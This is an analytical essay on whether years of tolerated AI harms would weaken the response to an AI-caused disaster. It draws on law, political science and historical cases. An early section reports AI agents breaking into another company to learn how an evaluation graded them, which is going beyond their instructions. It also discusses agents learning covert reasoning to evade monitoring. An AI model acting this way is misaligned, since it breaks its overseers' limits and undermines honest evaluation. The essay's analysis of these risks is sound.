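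Still, the case gives some reason to doubt that handling familiar harms will strengthen the response to an unfamiliar one. British officials had written plans and held exercises for pandemic influenza, and in 2019 many people at home and abroad thought the UK was among the best-prepared countries. Similarly, a country could have strict rules against AI fraud and a well-rehearsed plan for ransomware, but nobody with the power to make an AI company suspend an agent.

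### Cybercrime, poor security or misaligned agents

If an AI system caused a disaster through hacking or fraud, the incident would fit existing criminal categories fairly well. If the police found a person behind it, that person would take most of the blame. If they didn't, people would blame the victim for weak passwords or out-of-date software. Both explanations could be true, but neither would lead anyone to ask why the AI system was capable of the attack or why it went beyond its instructions.

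Experts disagreed about how to classify the agent incidents of 2026, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Most cybersecurity practitioners, they write, thought the companies had neglected basic precautions.

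Considerable evidence supports the security reading. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately against its own agents, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A company can adopt those methods now, before anyone understands why an agent behaves as it does. The security reading also makes it harder for a company to present its own carelessness as an unavoidable mystery of advanced AI.

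The alignment reading is concerned with future agents. Safety researchers worry that agents will learn to reason covertly, which would make them harder to monitor as they become more capable. If they do, better barriers around today's agents would give false comfort about later ones. The agents in this incident broke into another company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The damage was small, but it matters to these researchers because the agents were pursuing something nobody had asked for, and a more capable agent might do the same with worse results.

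Kapoor and Narayanan regard the incidents as mainly a security problem, but they don't think 30-year-old security methods are enough. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in AI control, meaning techniques that stop an agent from doing damage whatever its aims, and expect extra money to achieve more there than in alignment. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a known fix.

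The 2026 incidents can't settle the disagreement between the security and alignment readings, because the companies had not used the known controls properly. Future incidents could help if companies adopt those controls. The security reading will look better if agents then rarely get out, and the alignment reading will look better if they keep finding ways out.

The choice of label already affects the scope of the response. A government that sees a security failure will tend to regulate how companies test and contain their agents, while one that sees an alignment failure has more reason to slow the development of capable agents. Neither label shifts the blame to a criminal or the victim. Security practitioners blamed the AI companies, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to relatively small harms as fierce. So the familiar label did not protect the companies here, partly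 because the agents were bad at covering their tracks. Investigators would more easily mistake a stealthier agent for a criminal gang.

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that this kind of disagreement is unavoidable, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact". His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. People who already feared AI could see the threats as a warning, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could patch. Many people made jokes and songs about the threats because the chatbot could not carry them out. Gwern compares this with laughing at a small child who threatens to kill someone. We can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into safe adults, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about AI systems.

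Gwern also thinks the usual demand for a warning shot is circular. Sceptics say they will believe in the danger once an event convinces them, but they don't say what it would look like. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so they can always dismiss it as people dismiss near misses. This is a good argument against waiting for events to settle the debate. But people can say in advance what would change their minds, so it doesn't establish the conclusion Gwern draws from Sydney, that there will be no warning shots.

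The familiar label is sometimes correct. If a gang used an AI agent to shut down the substations, arrests and better network defences would be a sensible response, and a general halt to agent development might do little to stop the next gang. Officials can also blame AI too quickly, as the American homeland security secretary may have done after a series of outages. An investigation that starts by assuming a loss of control could waste as much time as one that starts by looking for a gang.

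### When people no longer trust the evidence

Even if investigators identify the cause correctly, people may not believe them. Once the public knows that anyone can make a convincing fake, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what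 is true, and another accused political opponents in order to rally supporters.

Both claims raised support for the politician when the story was a written report, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively across the experiments. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read the story with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false claim. Members of the opposing party also became more supportive.

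The claims mostly failed against video. Appeals to uncertainty had no clear effect in either video experiment, though appeals to supporters raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in one. People may find video harder to dismiss. The wording could also have contributed, because politicians in the video condition said someone had made a deepfake, whereas those in the text condition only had to deny the story.

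The evidence that people believed the lie is less clear. Earlier experiments found no significant change in belief in the scandal. In the last one, participants were asked more clearly whether the politician had really made the remark, and belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. A single false claim did not reduce general trust in the media compared with no response.

A more recent experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. The false claim raised ratings of the politician's leadership by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and made people more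 likely to think the video had been manipulated.

That result is less alarming than it looks, partly because the false claim was compared with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. Almost any denial would probably have done better. Grohmann and colleagues attribute only 0.20 of the 1.22 points to people's suspicion that the clip was fake. Most participants were also students who were unlikely to know the politicians. The experiment shows that a false claim can make people doubt a genuine video, but not that it would beat silence by as much as it beat an apology.

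Schiff and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether years of routine deepfakes would make it easier to deny the cause of a later disaster. They ran the same experiment in February 2021 and November 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent between the two. The effect of falsely claiming that text reports were misinformation rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.24 standard deviations for appeals to uncertainty and from 0.15 to 0.21 for appeals to supporters. These increases are small enough to be chance, and the two samples came from different survey platforms. In another of their experiments, a false claim of misinformation did not do significantly better than a plain denial. So politicians may be benefiting from lying as they did before deepfakes, with deepfakes adding little.

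Nobody in the city would believe that the blackout was fake, but the evidence of its cause would mostly be text, such as computer logs, the agent's messages and the company's internal emails. False claims worked best against text, and the company could say that an attacker had forged the logs. Investigators could check this by comparing the company's records with copies held by the electricity utility and the network provider. Fact-checking may also help with the public, since Schiff and colleagues found in a further experiment that it could eliminate the politician's gain.

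These checks take time, and a false claim could do most of its damage while they are under way. Such a claim would be particularly useful to officials who already had a familiar explanation. A minister who thinks a gang caused the power cut can justify continuing to look for the gang by saying the logs might be forged, without having to prove that they are.

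## How legal thresholds and tolerated acts set the point at which states respond

If a law already states how much harm makes an AI incident exceptional, officials find it harder to treat a blackout caused by AI as an ordinary crime. California, New York and the European Union have written such thresholds into law. Between countries, the limits are mostly unwritten and depend on what states have put up with before, so tolerated harms seem more likely to shift these limits than the written ones.

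### What the statutes count

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a publicly archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The definition also requires specific conduct by the model, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same test. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

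Developers must report some incidents that fall far short of a catastrophe. In both states, a developer must report losing control of a model if this injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply to other incidents and to the dangers that large developers must assess in advance.

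The EU's AI Act has no such figures. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that draft guidance treats a condition requiring hospital care as serious harm to health. *Article 55* of the act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports.

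| | California | New York | EU, most advanced general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | More than 50 dead or seriously injured; one injury is enough after a loss of control | Same | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Money | More than $1 billion | Same, excluding lost share value | "Serious harm to property", with no figure |
| Must one incident cause all the harm? | Yes, for the 50-person and $1 billion tests | Same | There is no total to reach |
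| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

The imagined power cut would be reportable under all three, because a company lost control of its agent and people died, but the deadlines could differ considerably. The European code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyberattack and ten for a death. The company could argue that the blackout was not irreversible because it ended after three days, and that its agent did not carry out a cyberattack because it used access it already had. If both arguments worked, the company would have ten days to report instead of two, and police might spend the extra eight days looking for a gang.

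### A billion dollars in small frauds

Suppose that, over a year, criminals use one company's frontier model to defraud 30,000 people of $40,000 each, roughly the FBI's average for AI-related complaints, for a total of $1.2 billion. Each fraud is a separate incident, and its $40,000 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold in the Californian and New York tests, so none would count as a catastrophe. The frauds would probably fail another part of the tests too, because the criminals were supervising the model.

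The legislators did have fraud in mind, since both laws list "theft by false pretense" among the crimes that a model might commit without oversight. If someone launched a single agent and it cheated all 30,000 people on its own, a prosecutor could argue that this was one incident, a term neither law defines. After the September 11 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether two planes had caused one insured event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, largely because some policies defined "occurrence" and others did not.

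The EU has one test that can add small harms together. An AI company commits a "widespread infringement" if, for example, it harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. It must report this within two days under the reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The rule would not cover thousands of frauds by unconnected gangs, and it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. EU lawmakers have also postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay did not include the duties for general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports.

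An advantage of a single-incident test is that tolerated harm can't loosen it the way it loosened NASA's standard for burnt seals. Under SB 53, the fifty-first death in an incident counts the same after ten years of AI fraud as after none. Legislators can still change the number, but so far they have lowered it. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) describes a version of the RAISE Act with the same threshold.

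If the single-incident test were abolished, a model with hundreds of millions of users might cross the threshold every year by contributing to $1 billion of assorted losses, just as any popular make of car contributes to many deaths. If every large developer were permanently over the threshold, officials would learn nothing from seeing it crossed. A test for accumulated harm would need a different measure, such as losses per million users or a sharp rise on the previous year.

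But the officials responsible for frontier AI currently do not see the frauds, even though the FBI counts them. California will begin publishing a yearly summary of critical safety incidents in 2027, and New York will do the same in 2028. The 30,000 frauds would not appear in either summary. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to the law, but it would have to learn of the frauds some other way.

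The final RAISE Act covers fewer warning signs than the original, although its casualty threshold is lower. The original version published by the New York State Senate defined a "safety incident" partly by whether an event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Most categories in the final version require someone to be hurt. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so under the two state laws as worded, the incident would be reportable only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a greater danger. The European code covers serious cyberattacks even if nobody is injured.

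When an incident crosses an American threshold, officials in both states must review the report and may pass it on, but the laws don't require them to suspend the model or investigate the company. The reports are also exempt from public records laws. The EU's rules for high-risk systems go further, requiring a national authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving a report. The American thresholds therefore protect reporting from habituation, but leave the response to officials' judgement.

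The European code lets a company that has several similar serious incidents close together include the later ones in its report on the first. This saves paperwork but could make the later incidents seem routine. However, the company must also describe any relevant patterns it has found, including data on near misses, and it may have to reconsider whether the model is safe enough after a serious incident or near miss.

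### When silence counts as acceptance

Many rules of international law come from custom. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted conclusions on how to identify these rules. State practice must be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent, and states must accept the practice as law, not just follow it out of habit. A state's failure to react over time can be evidence that it accepts a practice as law, provided that the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

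On this account, a government that quietly refunds the victims of AI fraud does not create any custom between states, because the fraudsters are private criminals. Hacking by governments could more plausibly create one, but the conditions are still hard to meet. A victim state cannot protest if it doesn't know who attacked it, and even if it does know, it may stay silent to protect its spies, which reveals little about its view of the law. Governments accused of hacking also usually deny it. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct by appealing to exceptions in that rule. A denial has a similar effect, since the government is not claiming a right to do what it denies doing.

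A state can also object rather than let its silence count against it. Under the commission's conclusions, a new customary rule doesn't bind a state that clearly and persistently objected while the rule was forming, unless the rule is one of the few from which no state may depart. This makes legal erosion much easier to stop than psychological habituation, because a foreign ministry can object through a series of letters.

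Governments have written few such letters about cyberattacks. Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, studied eleven cyber operations and found that the states involved were reluctant to discuss them in terms of international law. Their reluctance has left the law unclear without making the attacks lawful, so a minister facing a blackout caused by a cyberattack would have few precedents for calling it illegal.

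### From single attacks to accumulated ones

The most important threshold between states is an armed attack, which allows the victim to use force in self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, the court distinguished an armed attack from a mere frontier incident by its "scale and effects". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, adopts the same test. A cyber operation that kills people by shutting down a power station could therefore qualify as an armed attack. The manual is not binding, and the lawyers disagreed about operations that cause great economic damage but no physical harm.

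They did agree that when the same attacker, or several acting in concert, carries out a series of related operations, the victim may judge their combined scale and effects. This is the reverse of the single-incident rule in SB 53. France took a similar position in 2019, and in June 2021 NATO members recognised that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. Western governments had tolerated hacking for years before these declarations, so toleration had not stopped them from lowering their stated threshold, though it is unclear whether any of them would act on it.

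Some scholars think most of the rules states actually follow in cyberspace are tacit. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, and Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation* (2019), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that states have settled into an "agreed competition" below the level of armed conflict. They constantly spy on each other, steal secrets and interfere with each other's networks, and through repeated contact they learn which operations will provoke more than a reply in kind. The upper limit is an operation with effects equal to those of an armed attack.

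If this is right, tolerating small attacks may help preserve the upper limit, because both sides can see where ordinary competition ends. A government that ignores a thousand data thefts could still react violently to an attack on its power stations. But a tacit agreement is hard to observe, because states that have no interest in blacking out a rival's cities behave exactly like states that have agreed not to. The theory also assumes that the attacker understands the limit and weighs the consequences. An AI agent that departs from its assigned task has not taken part in any bargaining, and a government that mistook its actions for a rival's deliberate breach could retaliate against the wrong country.

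In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) asked Americans to consider cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks on the United States. Participants were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they saw the attacks as comparable in size. This suggests that people care about the means of an attack as well as its effects. Schneider had also seen that officials in American war games were slow to retaliate for cyberattacks.

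The experiment didn't vary the history of attacks, so it can't show that people have become used to hacking. They may think that a cyberattack is harder to attribute, or that bombing in response is disproportionate. If that is why they hold back, people in a country with no earlier AI harms would hold back too, which fits the no-gain version of the claim better than the weakening version. Support for bombing a foreign state is also a poor guide to support for regulating a company.

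Deaths may remove much of the reluctance. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of attacks. Only the lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation. The imagined power cut is lethal, so it would probably produce strong support too, whatever had come before it.

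### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. It disabled computers at many organizations, including Ukrainian banks and ministries, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

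Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. The US Treasury announced sanctions a month later, for NotPetya and for other Russian operations, including interference in the 2016 election. The EU did not impose sanctions over NotPetya until July 2020. These measures had legal force, but they were slow and aimed at particular officers and agencies. Neither Britain nor the United States called NotPetya an armed attack.

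Andy Greenberg, a journalist, argues in *Sandworm* (2019) that Western governments had invited something like NotPetya by doing so little when the same Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. His argument is mainly about what the hackers learned, and it is plausible, although they might have gone ahead anyway. It is harder to show that the earlier attacks weakened the response to NotPetya. Western governments did more about NotPetya than about the blackouts, but it also did far more damage to their own companies. They took a long time to respond to NotPetya, at least partly because attribution took work and allies were reluctant to confront Russia.

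The losses from NotPetya also led insurers to replace an ambiguity they had accepted with a firmer written threshold. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action, but New Jersey courts ruled in 2022 and 2023 that the exclusion did not cover NotPetya. The trial judge pointed out that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the wording. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its insurers to write explicit exclusions for serious state-backed cyberattacks.

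### Ransomware before and after Colonial Pipeline

By 2021, American institutions were used to ransomware, which had struck hospitals, schools and the city governments of Atlanta and Baltimore. In February 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, described a ransomware attack on a natural gas pipeline facility whose operator had shut down for about two days. CISA published advice for other companies, but the government's security guidelines for pipelines remained voluntary.

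On 7 May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and kept it closed for five days. Drivers queued for petrol, and many stations ran out. Within two days, the Department of Transportation had relaxed the limits on fuel drivers' working hours in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The FBI named the gang, DarkSide, on the third day. On 27 May, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, announced a binding order requiring pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours.

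Attacks using the same method hit the same industry about fifteen months apart. The first drew almost no official response, while the second led to binding rules. This is strong evidence against the idea that people who are used to a method will react weakly to anything done with it, since they reacted to the petrol queues. But tolerating the first attack delayed the binding rules, which the government could have introduced when the earlier victim shut down.

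Familiarity may even have made the response faster. The FBI had been investigating DarkSide since October 2020, and within about a month it recovered more than half of the 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid. But not everything that followed was due to the attack. President Biden signed an order on federal cybersecurity on 12 May, but officials had been preparing it since the discovery of a Russian espionage campaign the previous December.

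At first, the binding order covered only pipelines, and ransomware gangs kept attacking other sectors. In March 2022 Congress passed a wider law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, but it left the details to later rules. In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, exposed the data of about 190 million people. After an AI-caused blackout, a government might similarly protect its substations within weeks but leave hospitals exposed to harm from AI agents.

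### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama warned that his view of the Syrian civil war would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", but he didn't specify a number. These were the main events that followed.

| Date | Attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2013 | Several small attacks, some with the nerve agent sarin; the US estimated 100 to 150 deaths in all | The US promised military support to the rebels |
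| 21 August 2013 | Sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus; 1,429 deaths by the American estimate, though others were much lower | The US threatened air strikes, then agreed a disarmament plan with Russia on 14 September |
| From April 2014 | Repeated use of chlorine, usually with few deaths | Investigations and condemnation |
| 4 April 2017 | Sarin in Khan Shaykhun; more than 80 deaths | The US fired 59 cruise missiles three days later |
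| 7 April 2018 | Chlorine in Douma; about 43 deaths | The US, Britain and France launched air strikes a week later |

The United States tolerated several chemical attacks in Syria but still treated the much larger one at Ghouta as exceptional. In June 2013, the American government said that Syria had used chemical weapons several times, but it did not use force. Up to that point, this looks like a clear case of erosion. After Ghouta, the United States made a credible threat of force within days, and 24 days after the attack there was an agreement under which Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The earlier tolerance may, however, have encouraged the Syrian government to think it could get away with Ghouta.

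Enforcement was also incomplete. The British parliament voted against military action, and Obama asked Congress for permission but did not use force in 2013. Public weariness after the war in Iraq probably explains this better than any tolerance of chemical weapons. The disarmament deal removed declared stocks but let Syria keep chlorine, an industrial chemical, for purifying water. Using chlorine as a weapon was just as illegal, but outside governments treated it as less serious. In *Nowhere to Hide*, the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019, about 90 per cent of them after Ghouta.

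The later strikes are hard to explain by a threshold that simply rose with each tolerated attack. The United States launched missiles in 2017 after more than 80 people died in one morning, but had not done so in 2013 after 100 to 150 people died over many months. Part of the difference was a new president with different instincts. The pattern is also consistent with an unwritten test that considered the deaths in each attack separately rather than the cumulative total. By 2018 a chlorine attack could also trigger strikes if it killed enough people at once and the pictures reached the West.

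## When tolerated harms add up to a stronger response

In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at Syria in response to a chemical attack that killed fewer people than the small chemical attacks up to June 2013 had killed in total. The change of president may fully explain this, but the earlier attacks may also have contributed to the decision, even though nobody used force in response to them at the time. If unanswered harms add up in this way, ten years of AI crime could make a government respond more strongly to the power cut, the opposite of what the weakening version of the claim predicts.

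### From fluke to pattern

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how problems get official attention. Officials don't have time for every problem, and statistics alone rarely get them to take one up. That usually takes a focusing event, which Kingdon defined loosely enough to include a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. One accident may not be enough, because people can dismiss it as a fluke. A second or third is harder to dismiss because the accidents start to look like a pattern.

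Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his "potential focusing event" as sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. It affects a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The imagined power cut fits every part of this definition, but AI fraud is neither sudden nor rare. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 didn't fully meet the definition, because it unfolded over months, wasn't confined to one place and didn't surprise experts.

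Birkland's word "potential" matters because, as he points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until afterwards, and no event guarantees a change in policy. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but only if that deadlock or trend already exists.

Earlier harms could strengthen the response to a later incident. DeLeo and colleagues cite research showing that one-off events tend not to create an opportunity for new policy, whereas accumulated experience of the same problem does, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring places. They also note that officials can escape blame by calling an event unforeseeable. A minister could plausibly say this about the power cut in a country without earlier AI harms, but it would be a poor excuse after ten years of AI-assisted break-ins.

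### Pressure behind a barrier

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, explain why governments don't give each small harm a small response. Changing a policy takes bargaining and votes, and few people will make that effort over a weak signal. Policymakers also watch a few indicators and neglect the rest until they no longer can. For example, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out. Governments therefore respond too little for a long time and then respond out of proportion to the latest signal, though even that response may be less than the problem deserves.

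Another obstacle is what Baumgartner and Jones called a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. As long as people treat AI fraud as a matter for banks and the police, for example, few of those involved have a reason to ask what AI developers should do.

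Jones and Baumgartner simulated an institution that received a random signal in each of a million periods. It responded fully to signals above a threshold and partially or not at all to weaker ones. Whatever went unanswered carried over to the next period, unless a signal in the opposite direction cancelled it. The simulation produced many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, and higher thresholds made this pattern more extreme.

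Yearly changes in American federal spending categories between 1947 and 2003 have a similar shape, with an even sharper peak and fatter tails. If policymakers had weighed many sources of information in proportion, the changes should have formed a bell curve. The pattern is good evidence that governments act in bursts, but it doesn't show that accumulated harms caused them, because the budget data do not link spending changes to earlier events. In another simulation, Jones and Baumgartner gave one of five indicators 80 per cent of the weight, which also produced an unusual number of large changes without any backlog.

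### A toy model

A simple calculation shows what would have to happen for earlier harms to weaken the response. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. If E(t) is the pressure to act after period t, then

E(t) = (1 − d)E(t−1) + w·s(t)

where s(t) is the size of the harm in that period, w is the weight people give it, and d is the share of old pressure that they forget. The government acts when E reaches a threshold, C. Suppose there are four small AI harms of size 2, one per period, followed by a power cut of size 12. Unless stated otherwise, w is 1.

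| Assumptions | Pressure after the power cut | Threshold | Response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier harms | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Four earlier harms, nothing forgotten | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Four earlier harms, half of the pressure forgotten each period | 13.9 | 10 | Yes |
| Half forgotten, and the power cut gets half weight | 7.9 | 10 | No |
| Half forgotten, and the threshold has risen | 13.9 | 15 | No |

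With half the pressure forgotten each period, the four harms raise it to 2, 3, 3.5 and finally 3.75. Half of that is left when the power cut adds 12.

Forgetting can remove the boost that earlier harms give, but it can't bring the pressure below 12, the level the power cut would produce by itself. The response weakens only if people discount the power cut or institutions raise their threshold for acting. When forgetting removes half the pressure each period, the power cut must lose about a third of its weight before the government fails to act. In the text-message experiment by Pillai and colleagues, repeating headlines about corporate wrongdoing lowered people's ratings of how unethical it was by less than 2 per cent. That is far less than a third, although ratings of headlines aren't the same as the weight a government gives a disaster.

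In the model, a country could also tolerate small harms indefinitely and still respond to a large one. If people forget half the pressure each period, harms of size 2 can never push it above 4. If they forget nothing, a fifth small harm brings the pressure to 10, which is enough for the government to act before the power cut. We may therefore learn a good deal about the response to fraud from evidence that people stop noticing AI fraud, but very little about the response to a power cut.

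Earlier harms make the most difference to incidents just below the threshold. An incident of size 9 gets no response in a country with no earlier harms, but in a country that half forgets its four small harms, the pressure reaches 10.9 and the government acts. Numbing also matters most near the threshold, so whether the government responds to a medium-sized incident depends on which effect is larger.

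A serious weakness of the model is that it adds every harm to one total. In practice, the police may track AI fraud while the energy ministry tracks grid failures, so the pressure from the fraud never reaches the people dealing with the power cut. The response would then be about the same as in a country with no earlier AI harms, which fits the no-gain version of the claim. The model also predicts only whether a government acts, not what it does.

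### Why an event might count for less

Birkland gives an example of how earlier damage could lead people to discount an event. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland thinks the spill shocked people partly because they saw Alaska as a wilderness. He suggests that a spill in a heavily industrialised area might have seemed like one more in "a long series of insults on the environment". This is a guess about a hypothetical spill, but it is plausible and close to the argument about AI crime.

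Some evidence suggests that the public can come to pay less attention to disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares a year of Google searches about each of 18 hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Public attention was significantly lower during and after the pandemic. The researchers suggest that misinformation, political polarisation and the amount of information have reduced the influence of such events. However, with only six hurricanes per period, one storm that hits a big city can dominate the average. If the researchers are right about the causes, those causes would also affect countries that had never tolerated a similar harm.

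A severe disaster could raise the threshold by itself. *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a theoretical model of climate policy in which moderate disasters may strengthen efforts to reduce emissions, while severe ones can weaken them. A severe disaster destroys output and leaves less money for prevention, even if the public is more worried. After three days without power, a government might likewise spend everything on repairs and postpone AI regulation. But this would happen with or without ten years of AI fraud, so it isn't an effect of tolerating the fraud.

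### American hijackings, 1968 to 2001

American airline hijackings were a clear case of a normalised harm. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized more than 130 American aircraft. Many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, and the airlines told their crews to take them there. The planes and passengers usually came back soon afterwards, and the airlines thought searching every passenger would cost too much and drive customers away.

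The government reacted in small steps. From 1969, some airlines used metal detectors on passengers who matched a behavioural profile. In early 1972, the FAA required airlines to screen passengers but let them choose how. On 10 November, three men hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49, demanded millions of dollars and threatened to crash the plane into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The hijacking ended in Cuba after about 30 hours, and all the passengers survived. On 5 December, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect every passenger and carry-on bag, starting on 5 January 1973.

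More than 130 tolerated hijackings had therefore not stopped the FAA from issuing a broad, binding order within 25 days. They probably helped, because by then the agency had years of experience with metal detectors. But the hijackers' threat was also new, so accumulated pressure doesn't fully explain the order. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from about 30 in 1972 to a few a year. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to screening, because the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers.

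Screening did not change what crews expected of a hijacker. They still learned a cooperative approach, later known as the Common Strategy, of playing for time and accommodating hijackers until the plane could land. This had worked well when hijackers wanted a ride or a ransom, but it was useless on 11 September 2001, when they wanted to crash the planes. The hijackers of Flight 49 had threatened to do the same 29 years earlier, but the FAA had responded more to the weapons in their luggage than to the threat.

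People gave up the old assumption quickly once they had better information. Passengers on United Flight 93 learned by telephone that other hijacked planes had hit the World Trade Center, and they attacked their own hijackers about half an hour after the takeover. Sixty-six days after the attacks, Congress passed a law putting a new federal agency in charge of airport screening. Experience with earlier hijackings misled the people on the planes, but there is no sign that it weakened the government's response.

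For AI, this suggests that familiarity is most dangerous in the first hours of an incident, when engineers follow whatever plan worked last time. If the imagined agent moves from one city's substations to another's, what engineers do in those hours could matter more than any law passed two months later.

### The Cuyahoga River

Oil and rubbish on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, caught fire about a dozen times from 1868 onwards. A fire in 1952 did more than $1 million of damage but led to no national reform. On 22 June 1969 the river burned again for about half an hour, doing about $50,000 of damage to two railway bridges. In August *Time* magazine ran an article about the polluted river with a photograph of the 1952 fire, because firefighters had put out the new one before anyone could photograph it. The river became a national symbol of pollution, and in October 1972 Congress passed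 the Clean Water Act over President Nixon's veto.

The 1969 fire did less than a twentieth as much damage as the 1952 one. Cleveland's press gave it little space, which is roughly what we would expect if each harm weakens the reaction to the next. The strong reaction came from readers elsewhere who had not grown up with a burning river. Even when the people who suffer from a harm are used to it, others who are not may demand action. Similarly, if AI caused a blackout, the toughest response could come from a country where AI crime is rare.

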